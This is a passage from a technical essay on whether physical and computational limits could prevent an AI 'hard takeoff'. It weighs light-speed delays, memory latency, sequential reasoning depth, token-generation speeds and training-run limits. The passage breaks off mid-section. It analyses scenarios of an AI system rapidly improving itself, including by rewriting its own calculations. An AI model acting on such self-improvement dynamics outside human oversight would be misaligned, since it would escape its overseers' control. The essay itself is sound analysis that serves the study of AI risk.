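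Cannell compares this with the history of communication. When messengers took months to cross a continent, the delay was more than a billion times a neuron's basic cycle. The internet has reduced the ratio to about a hundred. For minds running a million times faster than ours, it would rise again to about a hundred million, the level before the telegraph. Cannell expects such minds to keep local copies of most of the internet and to drift apart into separate cultures, as human groups did when news travelled slowly.

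These delays don't make fast minds slow in calendar time. A mind that runs a million times faster than ours and waits a subjective day for a reply has waited less than a tenth of a second. The subjective speed of light describes how much of a possible speed-up is lost to waiting, while the length of a takeoff depends on delays in ordinary seconds.

### Delays that light does not cause

Most memory delays today have little to do with the speed of light. According to the reference page *memory hierarchy*, a computer's main memory takes about 80 nanoseconds to deliver data. The memory chips usually sit only centimetres from the processor, and light would cross 10 centimetres and return in less than a nanosecond, so circuitry accounts for nearly all of the delay. A hard disk takes about 5 milliseconds to find data because it has to move mechanical parts.

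The 2025 post on the cube-root law claims that the law also fits real computers. It compares the sizes and access times of an ordinary laptop's memories, from the registers inside the processor to the main memory, and finds that the cube root of a memory's size predicts its access time surprisingly well. This is weak evidence, because the author got the access times by asking a GPT model. Even if the figures are right, the speed of light cannot explain the fit, since most of the longer delays come from circuits.

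Distance already matters inside a chip, where a signal cannot cross from one side to the other in one clock cycle. ACCU's *Hard Upper Limit on Memory Latency* even argues that silicon technology has come very close to hard physical limits. For main memory, though, the gap between the actual delay of 80 nanoseconds and the theoretical minimum of one suggests that engineers have room to make a memory both larger and faster. Until they do, critics of a hard takeoff have a stronger argument if they cite measured delays instead of the speed of light.

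The cube-root law assumes a fixed density, but density can also rise. If memory and density both grow a thousandfold, the distance does not change. Sandberg cites an estimate by the nanotechnology researcher Eric Drexler that molecular storage could hold about 5 × 10^21 bits per cubic centimetre. At that density, a trillion parameters of 16 bits each would fit into a cube 15 micrometres wide, thinner than most human hairs. Nobody can build such a memory today, and heat might prevent a processor from using it at full speed.

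### Keeping data close

The cube-root law limits how fast a processor can reach the farthest data, but programs use some data more often than other data. The computing magazine ;login: explained in 2006 that fetching data from main memory can take a processor as long as executing hundreds of instructions, which is why processors keep copies of frequently used data in a cache. A cache also copies data in blocks, because a program that reads one item often needs its neighbours next. Engineers use the term "locality" for this tendency to use the same or nearby data again. They exploit it with a memory hierarchy, a series of memories in which each level is larger and slower than the one before.

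Suppose a cache handles 99% of requests in one nanosecond each, and the rest go to main memory and take 80 nanoseconds. The average is about 1.8 nanoseconds. If main memory becomes a thousand times larger and ten times slower, the average rises to about 9 nanoseconds. A better cache that handles 99.9% of requests would bring it back to 1.8. Locality can therefore offset the growth in delay, but only if the share of distant requests falls as the memory grows.

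Designers can go further and give each processor its own memory. *The Future of Memory* (2025) proposes small private slices of memory, only micrometres from the processors that use them, instead of huge memories that many processors share. *Processor-Time Tradeoffs under Bounded-Speed Message Propagation* (Bilardi and Preparata, 1995) argues that, because signals travel at a finite speed, p processors can work more than p times as fast as one. If a thousand processors divide the data of a single large memory among them, each has only a thousandth of it to reach. In an ideal three-dimensional case, each access would be ten times quicker, so the thousand processors together would be ten thousand times as fast as one.

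That works only if the task splits into parts that rarely need each other's data. In *Horizons of Parallel Computation*, Bilardi and Preparata (1993) concluded that at the physical limits only machines that connect neighbouring parts, such as a square mesh, could keep growing efficiently. Takahashi adds that an agent can station copies of itself in different places to respond quickly there, but the copies must exchange messages to act on the same information, which brings the delay back.

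Cannell and Tim Tyler, another LessWrong commenter, disagreed about how much this matters for intelligence. Cannell thought physics rules out planet-sized "Jupiter brains" and that a computer ten billion times smaller would probably be a better choice. Tyler replied that light takes only 22 milliseconds (actually about 42) to cross the Earth, which he considered a minor delay for a large brain. Cannell answered that the delay is minor only for a mind that thinks at human speed. Tyler also doubted that a large machine would need to synchronize all its parts, and asked whether it would be any slower at sorting, searching or factoring numbers. Cannell thought many of these tasks would scale badly too, and that practical general intelligence needs dense connections between its parts.

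Each was right about a different question. Cannell's limit applies to the size of a single, tightly unified mind at a given speed, not to the amount of work a large installation can do, and he expected data centres full of separate AIs. Sandberg suggests that even one mind could work at several speeds, as the brain does, with small modules that react quickly and a slower level that coordinates them. An AI research effort could have the same structure. Long-distance delays would then affect only the coordination, and the slowdown in research would depend on how often one group had to wait for another.

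### How much growth the speed of light allows

Sandberg included "lightspeed lags" in a mailing-list post on possible bottlenecks for an intelligence explosion. In *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable*, Loosemore (2011) and his co-author Ben Goertzel argue that evolution had to build brains from slow biological parts, so the same design in silicon and copper could run at least a thousand times faster before the speed of light became a problem. For this to be wrong, the brain would have to be close to two unrelated limits at once, which they consider an implausible coincidence.

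They are more cautious about bandwidth inside a single mind. If every part of working memory had to connect to every other part, a memory a thousand times larger would need about a million times as many connections. They concede that this might limit how deeply a system could think, but they don't expect it to limit the first few orders of magnitude in speed.

A mind that runs a thousand times faster than the brain can tolerate a delay of 10 microseconds, compared with 10 milliseconds for the brain. Light travels 3 kilometres in 10 microseconds, which is 30,000 times the width of a brain. The mind's memory could therefore grow about 27 trillionfold if delay rises with the cube root of memory size, or 900 millionfold if it rises with the square root, before light delays became as large relative to the pace of its thinking as nerve delays are in the brain.

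Loosemore and Goertzel, however, count a thousandfold increase in intelligence as an explosion even if it takes a century, so their reply does not establish that a hard takeoff is possible. But it is also difficult to rule one out using the speed of light alone, because light could make 86 billion successive crossings of a 300-metre data centre in a day.

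## Which steps of thinking must wait for earlier ones

A signal can cross a data centre billions of times a day, so signal delays can noticeably slow an AI system only if a great many crossings must happen one after another. How many must do so depends on the structure of the work. In a proof or a research project, some steps need earlier results while others can be done at the same time, and extra hardware speeds up only the steps that can be done at the same time.

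### Amdahl's law

The computer architect Gene Amdahl drew attention to this limit in 1967. If a fraction s of a job is sequential and p processors share the rest perfectly, then

speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/p)

Suppose a job takes 100 hours on one processor, and five of those hours go to steps that must run one after another. A hundred processors cut the other 95 hours to 57 minutes, so the job takes just under six hours and runs about 17 times as fast. With 10,000 processors it takes five hours and 34 seconds. No number of processors can make it run more than 100/5 = 20 times as fast.

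Amdahl's law does not set a minimum number of hours, because a processor that is twice as fast also halves the five sequential hours. The sequential share, s, can also change. John Gustafson pointed out in 1988 that people use bigger machines for bigger jobs, where the sequential share is often smaller. If the parallel work grows from 95 to 1,000 hours and the sequential part stays at five, s falls to about 0.5% and the maximum speed-up rises to about 200. A critic of hard takeoff who appeals to the law therefore needs evidence that the sequential part of AI research is large and will stay large.

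### Problems that seem to resist parallel hardware

Complexity theorists have tried to identify problems whose sequential part nobody can remove. They start from the class P, the problems that one processor can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size n. Many of these problems can be solved in only about (log n)^k steps, for some constant k, by using many processors in parallel, where the number of processors also grows no faster than a fixed power of n. For n = 1,000,000 and k = 2, that is about 400 steps instead of a million or more.

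A problem in P is P-complete if a computer with very little working memory can translate every other problem in P into it. A fast parallel method for one P-complete problem would therefore yield fast parallel methods for all of P. Most theorists believe no such method exists, but nobody has proved it.

*The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard example, the circuit value problem, which is the problem of finding the output of a network of logic gates from its inputs. The obvious method is to evaluate each gate once the gates that feed it have finished, and nobody knows a way to avoid most of the waiting in every circuit. The same seems to be true of Rule 110, a row of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends only on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. Although just eight simple rules determine each new row,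 the millionth row is very hard to predict without working through the rows before it.

These results concern the worst case. A circuit with a million gates might have only 50 layers, and then it takes 50 steps. P-completeness also does not rule out a moderate saving, such as doing a million steps' work in a thousand rounds. And a parallel method may give an approximate answer that is good enough in practice, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge.

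### Layers and chains of thought

A transformer produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token passes through the same fixed number of layers. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, worked out how much sequential computation this allows in Google's Gemma 3 models. They broke each network into elementary operations and counted the operations in the longest chain where each depends on the one before, as if every operation had its own processor. Adding eight numbers, for instance, counts as three steps, because the processors can add four pairs at once, then two pairs, then one.

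The largest model studied, with 27 billion parameters, takes at most 11,662 sequential steps per token. Doubling the length of the text adds only 20 steps, so a longer problem gives the model hardly any more sequential computation per token.

A model can do more steps in sequence if it writes out intermediate results, known as a chain of thought, because each new token passes through all the layers again and can build on the tokens before it. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) shows that without a chain, a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve. With T steps of chain of thought, a suitable transformer can solve any problem that a circuit with T gates can solve. But the chain must grow with the problem. According to *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*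 (2023), a chain whose length grows only with the logarithm of the input length adds little, while one that grows in proportion to the input length helps with sequential problems.

These theorems describe what some transformer could do. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) proves that every transformer, however it was trained, can be no more accurate than the best fixed-depth circuit if its chain of thought is replaced with text that does not depend on the chain's content, such as filler.

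They tested this with a task that amounts to tracking the order of five cards through a list of rearrangements. There are 60 possible orders, so a guess is right one time in 60. Small transformers that wrote down the order after each rearrangement solved lists of 8 to 128 rearrangements, but their accuracy fell to chance when the researchers erased these intermediate results. Models trained without writing them down solved short lists but failed on longer ones, and adding layers only increased the length at which they failed.

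This is good evidence that chains of thought help models compute their answers, but the task is sequential only in a weak sense. A parallel computer can combine the rearrangements in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, which takes seven rounds for 128 rearrangements. So the experiment shows that a fixed number of layers is not enough for lists of every length, but not that the rearrangements have to be combined one at a time.

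He and colleagues also erased the chains of open reasoning models on two sets of competition mathematics problems, which lowered accuracy by 52 to 82 percentage points. Shuffling the sentences of a finished chain did not lower accuracy, but shuffling its individual tokens lowered it as much as erasing the chain did. A model can evidently find the answer in the finished sentences in any order, so the sequential work is in writing them.

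Kurtulush (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, found a similar contrast between kinds of question. In three small open models, chain of thought raised accuracy by 54 to 68 points on two mathematics benchmarks, but by less than five points on two sets of mostly factual and science questions. Kurtulush classes the mathematics as P-complete, but only as a rough label. Problems in the easier mathematics benchmark take two to eight steps of arithmetic, while a single pass through a model of this kind may allow thousands of elementary steps. The theorem behind the study guarantees failure only for prompts of more than about 10^(10^34) tokens. The models probably fail without chain of thought because they have not learned to do the calculation within a single pass, and a differently trained model might need fewer written steps.

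### The serial scaling hypothesis

Liu and colleagues make a broader claim, called the serial scaling hypothesis. They argue that progress on many important tasks, including reasoning, decision making and predicting physical systems, requires more sequential steps, not just more parallel computation. In their sudoku example, many people could fill in different squares of a set of easy puzzles at once. A hard puzzle may take the same total effort, but each square depends on others, so extra people hardly help.

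Liu and colleagues' main examples are cellular automata such as Rule 110, colliding particles, sequential decisions and mathematical questions. The argument about particles relies on a 1982 design for a computer made of billiard balls. Since suitably arranged balls can carry out any computation, a fast parallel method for predicting every such system would also be a fast parallel method for solving every problem in P. For decisions, they prove that in some environments even an approximately optimal choice is inherently sequential, assuming that P-complete problems are. But they built these environments for the proof by making the agent choose between two logic circuits, and an AI researcher's decisions need not involve such a choice.

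Existing experiments give some evidence about whether steps of thinking must happen in sequence. In the board game Hex, programs played better when they searched more positions before each move, but a larger search also uses more computation, so this is little evidence about sequence. Stronger evidence comes from neural networks that control a simulated humanoid, where a network with eight layers did better than one with four layers that were each 16 times as wide. In mathematics, Pranjal Aggarwal and Sean Welleck found that one longer chain of thought beat a majority vote among several shorter ones for the same number of tokens.

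A vote is a crude way to use parallel attempts, though, and they can beat one long run when a computer can check the answers. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave frontier models either one long run or ten runs a tenth as long, and counted a task as solved if any run solved it. Splitting the budget raised the average score on all five benchmarks. The score rose from 42% to 61% on the expert questions of Humanity's Last Exam, but only from 62.5% to 65.3% on the research-level problems of FrontierMath. Ten parallel runs could also finish up to ten times sooner than one long run.

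The length of each run still mattered. On FrontierMath, splitting the budget helped only when the total reached 9 to 10 million tokens, or about a million per run. Newer models also gained less from splitting, and three of them did worse on FrontierMath with ten runs than with one. That result rests on only 12 problems, but it suggests that models are getting better at using long chains of reasoning.

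Parallel attempts take a lot of computation when success is rare. *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (2026) reports that once a model has solved the easy problems, each further problem often requires exponentially more computation. A chain of 30 yes-or-no steps illustrates why. About a billion processors could follow every possible sequence of answers at once and keep the consistent one, but ten more steps would require about a thousand times as many processors. Guessing can therefore replace a short chain, or a long one whose steps are mostly predictable, but not a long one with many unpredictable steps.

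The speed of an intelligence explosion depends more on the length of the longest chain than on the total amount of computation. Some researchers now measure this length. *Parallel-Probe* (2026), for example, reports "sequential tokens", the number of tokens in the longest chain, separately from the total. Liu and colleagues do not estimate this length for AI research, and they say more work is needed to measure how sequential real tasks are.

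### A billion steps in a row, or a hundred

Yudkowsky counts processing speed among an AI's advantages, and he makes a stronger claim in a passage that Cannell quotes in *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*. Yudkowsky says a skilled builder could create general intelligence with fewer total operations per second on a machine that can perform a billion operations in a row each second than on one that can perform only a hundred, the rate he assumes for neurons. He considers this obvious because some tasks take few operations in sequence but immensely many in parallel, and no tasks take few in parallel but immensely many in sequence.

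Cannell replies that, in practice, physics allows only parallel computation to be efficient. A purely serial processor would use a large chip's almost 100 billion transistors to carry out one instruction per clock cycle. Cannell estimates that the chip could instead do tens or perhaps hundreds of thousands of low-precision calculations per cycle, or billions of operations if engineers laid it out like a brain. He adds that the AI systems closest to general intelligence are highly parallel and, in one sense, shallower than the brain, since transformers have no internal loops.

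Yudkowsky is right about the number of operations. A serial machine can imitate a parallel one by doing its operations one at a time, so it never needs many more of them, and on some problems it may need far fewer. But if a chip can do 10,000 parallel operations in the time of one serial operation, a serial method must use 10,000 times fewer operations just to match the parallel method's speed. Cannell's point explains why AI developers buy parallel hardware, and Yudkowsky's passage doesn't show that general intelligence is a task where a serial method would save that many operations.

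AI can still be fast despite Cannell's point. Graphics processors run at more than a billion cycles per second and do thousands of operations in each cycle, so a designer can have both fast steps and many parallel ones. A year of human thought contains at most about 3 billion neural steps in a row, by Yudkowsky's figure. A machine that did a billion steps per second would finish them in three seconds. If it needed a thousand steps to imitate each neural step, the year would take 53 minutes and a decade about nine hours.

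This is a minimum, since it assumes that the machine has enough parallel hardware for everything the brain does at once and loses no time moving data. Real systems produce tokens much more slowly than their sequential depth would allow. Still, sequential dependence within thought cannot rule out a hard takeoff by itself, because the steps would have to be slow as well as numerous.

### Shortening the chain

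The number of sequential steps can also fall, because a seemingly unavoidable chain may come from the method rather than the problem. The classic example is the prefix sum, a list of running totals. For the numbers 3, 1, 4, 1, the totals are 3, 4, 8, 9, and the natural method computes each from the one before. A parallel method first adds each number to the one on its right, which gives 3, 4, 5, 5. It then adds each result to the one two places to its right, which gives 3, 4, 8, 9. The distance doubles each round, so a million totals take 20 rounds instead of almost a million successive additions. The simple version of this method does up to 20 times as many additions, but all the additions in a round can run at the same time.

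The trick works for addition because the grouping does not matter, and it works for any other operation with that property, including the card rearrangements. It also works for some processes in which each state depends on the last. If every step multiplies the state by the same matrix M, a computer can find the effect of 1,024 steps by squaring M ten times. State-space models, a family of neural networks, use linear updates for this reason.

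Language models underwent a similar change when transformers replaced recurrent networks as the standard design. A recurrent network updates an internal state after every token, so it cannot process the fourth token until it has finished the third. During training, a transformer receives the whole text and can process every position at once. Liu and colleagues give the example of a model with 96 layers and a text of 32,768 tokens. Training on the text takes 96 sequential steps, one per layer, whereas writing a text of that length takes 96 × 32,768 = 3,145,728.

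Transformers replaced the recurrent network's calculation with one that has fewer dependencies. This made them less powerful in some ways, since without a chain of thought they cannot track the cards through a long list. Their developers accepted this because they wanted a good language model, which did not require reproducing the recurrent network's calculation. An AI system trying to improve itself would also be free to replace one calculation with another. P-completeness may make a particular problem hard to speed up, but it does not prevent a researcher from reaching the same goal by solving a different problem.

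Some processes also do less sequential work than their number of steps suggests. Diffusion models, which most image generators use, start from noise and refine it repeatedly. Liu and colleagues prove that a diffusion model cannot solve inherently sequential problems, even with infinitely many refinements, if its network has a fixed depth, is well trained and produces an output of fixed size. In one experiment they cite, a diffusion model for text did about as well with 32 steps as with 1,024.

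Parallel training is also limited, because each update to a model's weights depends on the one before. Liu and colleagues tried to extend their theory from finished models to training, but could neither find a theorem about it nor prove one.

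## How parallel hardware hides delay, and what it cannot hide

AI chips can calculate much faster than their memory can supply data. On Nvidia's B200, a graphics processor (GPU) for data centres, Jarmusch and Chandrasekaran (2025), in *Microbenchmarking NVIDIA's Blackwell Architecture*, measured about 11 clock cycles between one small matrix multiplication and the next that depends on it. Fan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting How Die Scaling Breaks GPU Fine-grained Scheduling*, found that a fetch from the same chip's main memory takes about 552 cycles, or 920 if the data belong to the other half of the chip. A program that fetched data, did one multiplication and then fetched more would leave the matrix units idle 98% of the time.

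Distance may be part of the reason. On the earlier H200, the two delays are 490 and 655 cycles. Fan and colleagues suggest that the B200 is slower because it is larger, with two pieces of silicon joined together. They made some common operations up to 22% faster by storing data in the same half of the chip as the circuits that use it.

### Switching, overlapping and batching

GPU designers mostly accept this delay and hide it by keeping the hardware busy with other work while one task waits for its data. According to *Dissecting GPU Utilization for LLM Inference on Nvidia Hopper* (2026), the H100 has 132 processor blocks, each with four schedulers and room for 64 "warps", which are groups of 32 threads that execute the same instruction together. Each scheduler therefore has up to 16 warps to choose from. When one warp requests data from memory, the scheduler switches to another that already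 has its data. If every warp has 35 cycles of work per request, the other 15 warps fill 525 cycles. By then the first warp's data have arrived, assuming the H200's shorter delay of 490 cycles.

A GPU can also overlap the stages of a single task. While the matrix units multiply one block of numbers, other circuits copy the next block into a small nearby memory. If loading a block takes 10 microseconds and multiplying it takes 8, a hundred blocks take 1,008 microseconds instead of 1,800.

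Language models also need batching, because they do very little arithmetic with each number they fetch. To write one token, a dense model (one that uses all its weights for every token) reads every weight from memory and uses it for one multiplication and one addition. With 16-bit weights, that is one operation per byte. The H100 can do about 214 operations in the time it takes to fetch a byte, so a model writing for a single user leaves more than 99% of the arithmetic capacity idle. If the GPU serves 214 users at once, it can fetch each weight once and use it for all of them.

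Larger batches eventually make each user wait longer. When Jarmusch and Chandrasekaran ran the model Mixtral 8x7B on a B200, it processed one text of 2,048 tokens in 12.3 milliseconds and 32 such texts together in 89.3 milliseconds. Throughput was 4.4 times as high with the larger batch, but each text took seven times as long.

### Little's law

Little's law, a result from the study of queues, gives the amount of data that must be on its way at any moment to keep a memory fully busy:

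data in flight = bandwidth × latency

The same law applies to a postal service. If it delivers 1,000 letters a day and each takes three days, 3,000 letters are in transit.

Nvidia's B300 has a memory bandwidth of roughly 8 terabytes per second, according to *Matching Workloads to Blackwell* (2026). *FP8 is All You Need (Part 1)* (2026) assumes a delay of about 700 nanoseconds. To use its full bandwidth, the chip then needs 8 × 10^12 × 7 × 10^−7 = 5.6 million bytes in flight, or about 37 kilobytes per processor block. Programmers can reach this amount by running more warps or by having each thread make several independent requests before it needs the first answer, as *Concurrency Response of Plain Global Loads on the NVIDIA H100* (2026) explains.

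*The GPU Needs an Operating System* (2026) reports that on a GPU with 188 processor blocks, 8 active blocks achieved 37% of the highest bandwidth, 16 achieved 72% and 24 achieved 99%. The other 164 blocks added almost nothing. With about 96 kilobytes of requests each, 24 blocks have 2.3 megabytes in flight, which is the amount Little's law requires for that chip.

By the same law, a memory that takes longer to respond needs more data in flight to deliver the same speed. High-bandwidth flash holds 16 times as much data per stack as today's GPU memory and can send it just as fast, but it takes about 20 microseconds to respond instead of one, so a GPU would need 40 megabytes in flight instead of 2. *SlipStream* (2026) reports simulations in which seven language models ran 10.8 times slower on average with this flash than with a version that responded as quickly as today's memory. Giving the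 GPU 20 times as many slots for pending requests raised its speed to only 14.6% of what the faster-responding version would allow, because the programs did not make enough requests at once.

However, a dense language model reads the same weights in the same order for every token, so software could in principle request them long before it needs them. This matters for premise 3 of the physical argument because, even if a larger memory takes longer to reach, the delay slows a program only if the program cannot determine early enough which data it will need.

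### What happens to a single chain

In some calculations, a computer cannot request data in advance because each memory read determines where the next one goes. *PoSME* (2026) proposes a way to prove that a computer has carried out a long chain of such reads one after another. An H100 has room for 80 of these chains, each with its own gigabyte of memory. A single chain uses about 0.1% of the chip's bandwidth, and all 80 together use less than 9%. A second H100 would make room for 80 more chains but would not speed up any of them.

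Language models fall between these extremes. The weights a dense model will read are known in advance, so the hardware can hide much of the memory delay. But the normal calculation for the next token cannot start until the current token has been chosen, and every token takes many multiplications in sequence.

### Erdil's 50 tokens per second

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Epoch, estimated how fast a model can generate text under this constraint in his 2024 post *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*. He was responding to the common argument that AI thinks many orders of magnitude faster than humans because a processor takes a billion steps per second and a neuron takes a hundred.

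Erdil points out that a GPU does nothing useful for a language model in one cycle. On the A100, an older Nvidia chip, even the smallest matrix multiplication takes about 4.5 microseconds, or more than 6,000 cycles. One that makes good use of the hardware takes about 100 microseconds. A typical large model has around 100 layers, each with at least two multiplications that must happen in sequence:

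100 microseconds × 200 = 20 milliseconds per token, or 50 tokens per second

In the comments, Erdil equates this to about 20 words per second, compared with one word per second for a fast typist. He accepts that AI can think faster than humans, but not ten million times faster. He warns against using tokens per second to measure the speed of thought. GPT-4 took longer per token than GPT-3.5, but he considers it faster at thinking through hard tasks because its tokens were better.

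Erdil prefers to compare AIs and humans by the total computation they can do. One commenter objected that a faster chain of thought speeds up history in a way that extra throughput does not, since decades of thinking could then fit into a year. The speed of a chain of thought is the more relevant measure for hard takeoff.

The estimate of 50 tokens per second was fair for the hardware and practice of the time, but it is not a physical limit. Most of the 20 milliseconds comes from requiring each multiplication to use the chip efficiently. If each took only the minimum of 4.5 microseconds, 200 of them would take 0.9 milliseconds, and the model could write about 1,100 tokens per second. To make the multiplications that fast, an operator would have to split the model over many chips, which would then have to exchange their results.

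### Splitting a model over many chips

Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, works out how far this splitting can go. In the simplest version of his model, with short texts and small batches, the time per token on G GPUs is

2a(√G − 1) + m/G

Here m is the time one GPU would need to read all the weights, and a is the number of exchanges per token multiplied by the time a message takes between neighbouring GPUs. Adding GPUs reduces the time spent reading weights but increases the time spent on exchanges.

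Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, has 70 billion weights. One H100 would need 42 milliseconds to read them, so a single GPU with enough memory could write 24 tokens per second. Each of the model's 80 layers requires four exchanges, at one microsecond per message, so a is 0.32 milliseconds. The time per token is shortest with 26 GPUs, at 4.3 milliseconds, which allows 234 tokens per second. With 100 GPUs the same formula gives 6.2 milliseconds, because the extra waiting outweighs the faster reading. In 2024, the fastest service on Nvidia chips ran this model at about 150 tokens per second.

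For typical dense models, Erdil finds that the shortest possible time per token grows roughly with the square root of the number of parameters. Measurements by Reiner Pope and colleagues on Google's chips fit this rule closely. Their best times per token were 4 milliseconds for a model with 8 billion parameters, 13 for one with 62 billion and 32 for one with 540 billion. This is good evidence that a larger learner takes longer over each step, although the speed of light contributes little to the delay. The effect is mild, since a model a hundred times larger takes only about ten times as long per token.

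Long chains of thought slow a model down further. Mistral Large 2 stores about 360 kilobytes of intermediate results for each token of text and rereads all of them to generate each new token. After 100,000 tokens, it has to read 36 gigabytes of these results per new token, in addition to 244 gigabytes of weights. DeepSeek-V3 stores about a sixth as much per token because it compresses the results.

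Several other changes make models write faster:

- **On-chip memory.** The company Groq keeps weights in memory on the same chip as the processor, which can deliver up to 80 terabytes per second, compared with 3.3 for the H100. In 2024 its services were only two to three times as fast as the best ones on Nvidia chips. This fits Erdil's formula, in which the shortest time for a large model depends roughly on the cube root of the reading time. Reading 24 times faster therefore gives a gain of about 2.9.
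- **Sparse models.** A mixture-of-experts model has to read only some of its weights for each token. In a more detailed version of Erdil's calculation, DeepSeek-V3 reaches at most 215 tokens per second on H100s, compared with 122 for the dense Llama 3.1 405B, although DeepSeek-V3 has more parameters in total.
- **Fewer bits per weight.** Halving the precision of the weights makes a model about 20% to 26% faster.

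Newer chips help less than their specifications suggest. In Erdil's calculation, the highest speed for Llama 3 70B rises only from 105 tokens per second on the V100 to 132 on the A100 and 152 on the H100.

At 50 tokens per second, a chain of a million tokens takes 5.6 hours, so about 30 can run one after another in a week. At 234 tokens per second, each chain takes 71 minutes and about 140 fit in a week, if we ignore the slowdown from long texts. Speeds like these would rule out a takeoff within a week if getting far beyond human level took thousands of such chains in sequence, but nobody knows how many it would take.

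### Speculative decoding

A model that generates text for one user leaves most of the GPU's arithmetic units idle. *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding* (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, 2022) describes a way to use this spare capacity to speed up a single chain, much like the conditional replies in postal chess.

A small, fast draft model guesses the next few tokens, say five. The large model then checks all five in a single pass, because it can process every position of an existing text at once. It keeps the guesses before the first one it rejects, replaces that one with its own token and discards the rest. If it accepts all five, it adds a sixth. Each pass therefore produces between one and six tokens, and takes about as long as a pass that generates one token if there is enough spare arithmetic capacity.

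If the draft model proposes a token with probability q and the large model gives that token probability p, the large model accepts it with probability p/q, or always if p is at least q. After a rejection, the large model samples a replacement from the tokens for which p is greater than q, with probability proportional to p − q.

Suppose the large model would write "cat" 30% of the time and "dog" 70%, while the draft model writes "cat" 60% of the time and "dog" 40%. The large model accepts "cat" half the time the draft model proposes it, so "cat" appears 30% of the time. It accepts every "dog", which accounts for 40%, and replaces each rejected "cat" with "dog", which adds the remaining 30%. The output has the same probabilities as if the large model had written it alone.

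If the large model accepts each guess with the same probability α, independently of the others, and the draft has γ tokens, then

expected tokens per pass = (1 − α^(γ+1)) / (1 − α)

For α = 0.8, a draft of two tokens gives 2.44 tokens per pass, a draft of five gives 3.69 and a draft of ten gives 4.57. No draft length can give more than 1/(1 − α) = 5. The gains shrink because a guess counts only if the large model has accepted all the guesses before it, as *Factorization-Guided Training and Inference for Diffusion-Drafted Speculative Decoding* (2026) explains. At α = 0.8, the tenth guess counts only 11% of the time.

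Writing the draft also takes time. If one step of the draft model takes a fraction c of the time the large model needs for a pass, the speed-up is the expected number of tokens per pass divided by 1 + γc. With c = 0.05 and γ = 5 guesses, 3.69 tokens per pass become a speed-up of about 2.95. The large model also wastes work on rejected guesses, and in this case does about 1.63 times as many operations per token. The extra operations add little time only if the arithmetic units would otherwise be idle, so a service that already fills them with large batches gains less.

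Leviathan and colleagues measured speed-ups of two to three times for a model with 11 billion parameters. Erdil found acceptance rates of 0.7 to 0.9 for pairs of Llama models and calculated that the method could raise the speed of Llama 3.1 405B from 35 to 71 tokens per second at a slightly higher price per token. *Acceptance Dynamics Across Cognitive Domains in Speculative Decoding* (2026) reports lower rates, from 0.52 for mathematics to 0.57 for chat. By the formula, these rates limit the speed-up to between 2.1 and 2.3 times.

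Better methods can raise these figures somewhat. *Beneath the Tokens* (2026) studies a system with a draft model designed to predict several tokens ahead. *Overcoming Joint Intractability with Lossless Hierarchical Speculative Decoding* (2026) proves that, for any draft longer than one token, a different acceptance rule accepts more tokens on average than the original rule without changing the output's probabilities.

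In speculative decoding, a tenfold speed-up requires the large model to accept at least 90% of the tokens the small model proposes, and a hundredfold speed-up requires at least 99%. A small model that agreed with the large one so often could almost replace it. Speculative decoding can therefore speed up the predictable parts of a chain of thought, but it saves little time on the steps that only the large model can work out.

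### A circuit for every connection

In the comments under Erdil's post, an engineer who works on AI accelerators argued that a machine nobody has yet built could run a brain-sized network about a million times faster than the brain. Every connection in the brain has its own wire and synapse, and they all work in parallel at roughly 1,000 cycles per second. The machine could likewise have a separate multiplier for every connection, but run at the H100's 1.755 billion cycles per second. He calculated that a network with 175 billion weights would need about 310,000 times as many multipliers as one H100 contains.

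Another participant objected that a brain-sized version would be too large. With 10^15 multipliers, the chip would be about two billion times the size of an H100 and cover about two square kilometres. Light needs more than three microseconds to travel one kilometre, so a single clock signal for the whole chip could tick at most about 300,000 times per second, which is 300 times as fast as the brain rather than a million times.

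The engineer replied that nobody would build it as one chip with one clock. He proposed about 10,000 chips with optical links between them, where a group of chips computes each layer and every multiplier starts on its next input as soon as it finishes the last. The objector asked whether the longer communication delays would slow each token in much the same way. The engineer's design hides delay as a GPU does, by working on other inputs in the meantime, but a single chain of thought still has to pass through all the layers in turn.

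The engineer also estimated the delay along a single chain of neurons, assuming that a human reaction involves about 187 layers and takes 187 milliseconds. He calculated that a machine running these layers a million times faster would need a clock speed of 6 to 10 gigahertz and only about a metre of optical cable in total. But a metre of cable cannot span two square kilometres of silicon. If the 187 layers share that area equally, each covers a square about 100 metres wide. Light needs about 64 microseconds to cross 187 such squares in sequence, so the machine could be at most about 2,900 times as fast as the brain. Stacking the chips would shorten the distances but make the chips harder to cool.

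The delay is much shorter for the smaller network, whose 175 billion weights need about 310 square metres of silicon. If Erdil's 200 successive multiplications share this area equally, each gets a square a little over a metre wide, which light crosses in 4 nanoseconds. The engineer allows about ten clock cycles per layer, which take 6 nanoseconds at the H100's speed. Each multiplication would then take about 10 nanoseconds in total, and a token about two microseconds, so the machine could produce 500,000 tokens per second. This rough calculation leaves out many other delays, but even at 1% of that speed the machine would be a hundred times faster than Erdil's 50 tokens per second.

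The engineer himself does not expect anyone to build such a machine, because the same silicon and power are worth more in slower systems that share their hardware among many tasks. The machine would also come too late for an AI system already in a hard takeoff. A commenter in the same discussion noted that manufacturing a chip takes months, so during a takeoff of days or weeks the system would have to run on existing chips.

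## How delay limits the size and speed of a training run

A language model learns through a long series of small corrections to its weights, called updates. For each update, the hardware runs a batch of text forwards through all the layers and compares the model's predictions with the real text. It then works backwards through the layers to calculate the gradient, which shows how each weight should change to reduce the errors. The next update starts from the corrected weights, so it can't begin until the current one finishes. Within an update, the layers also have to be computed one after another, because each needs the result from the one before it in the forward pass and the one after it in the backward pass.

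*Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) calculates how large a training run can become before these waits keep it from finishing in three months.

### The latency wall

The shortest possible duration of a run is

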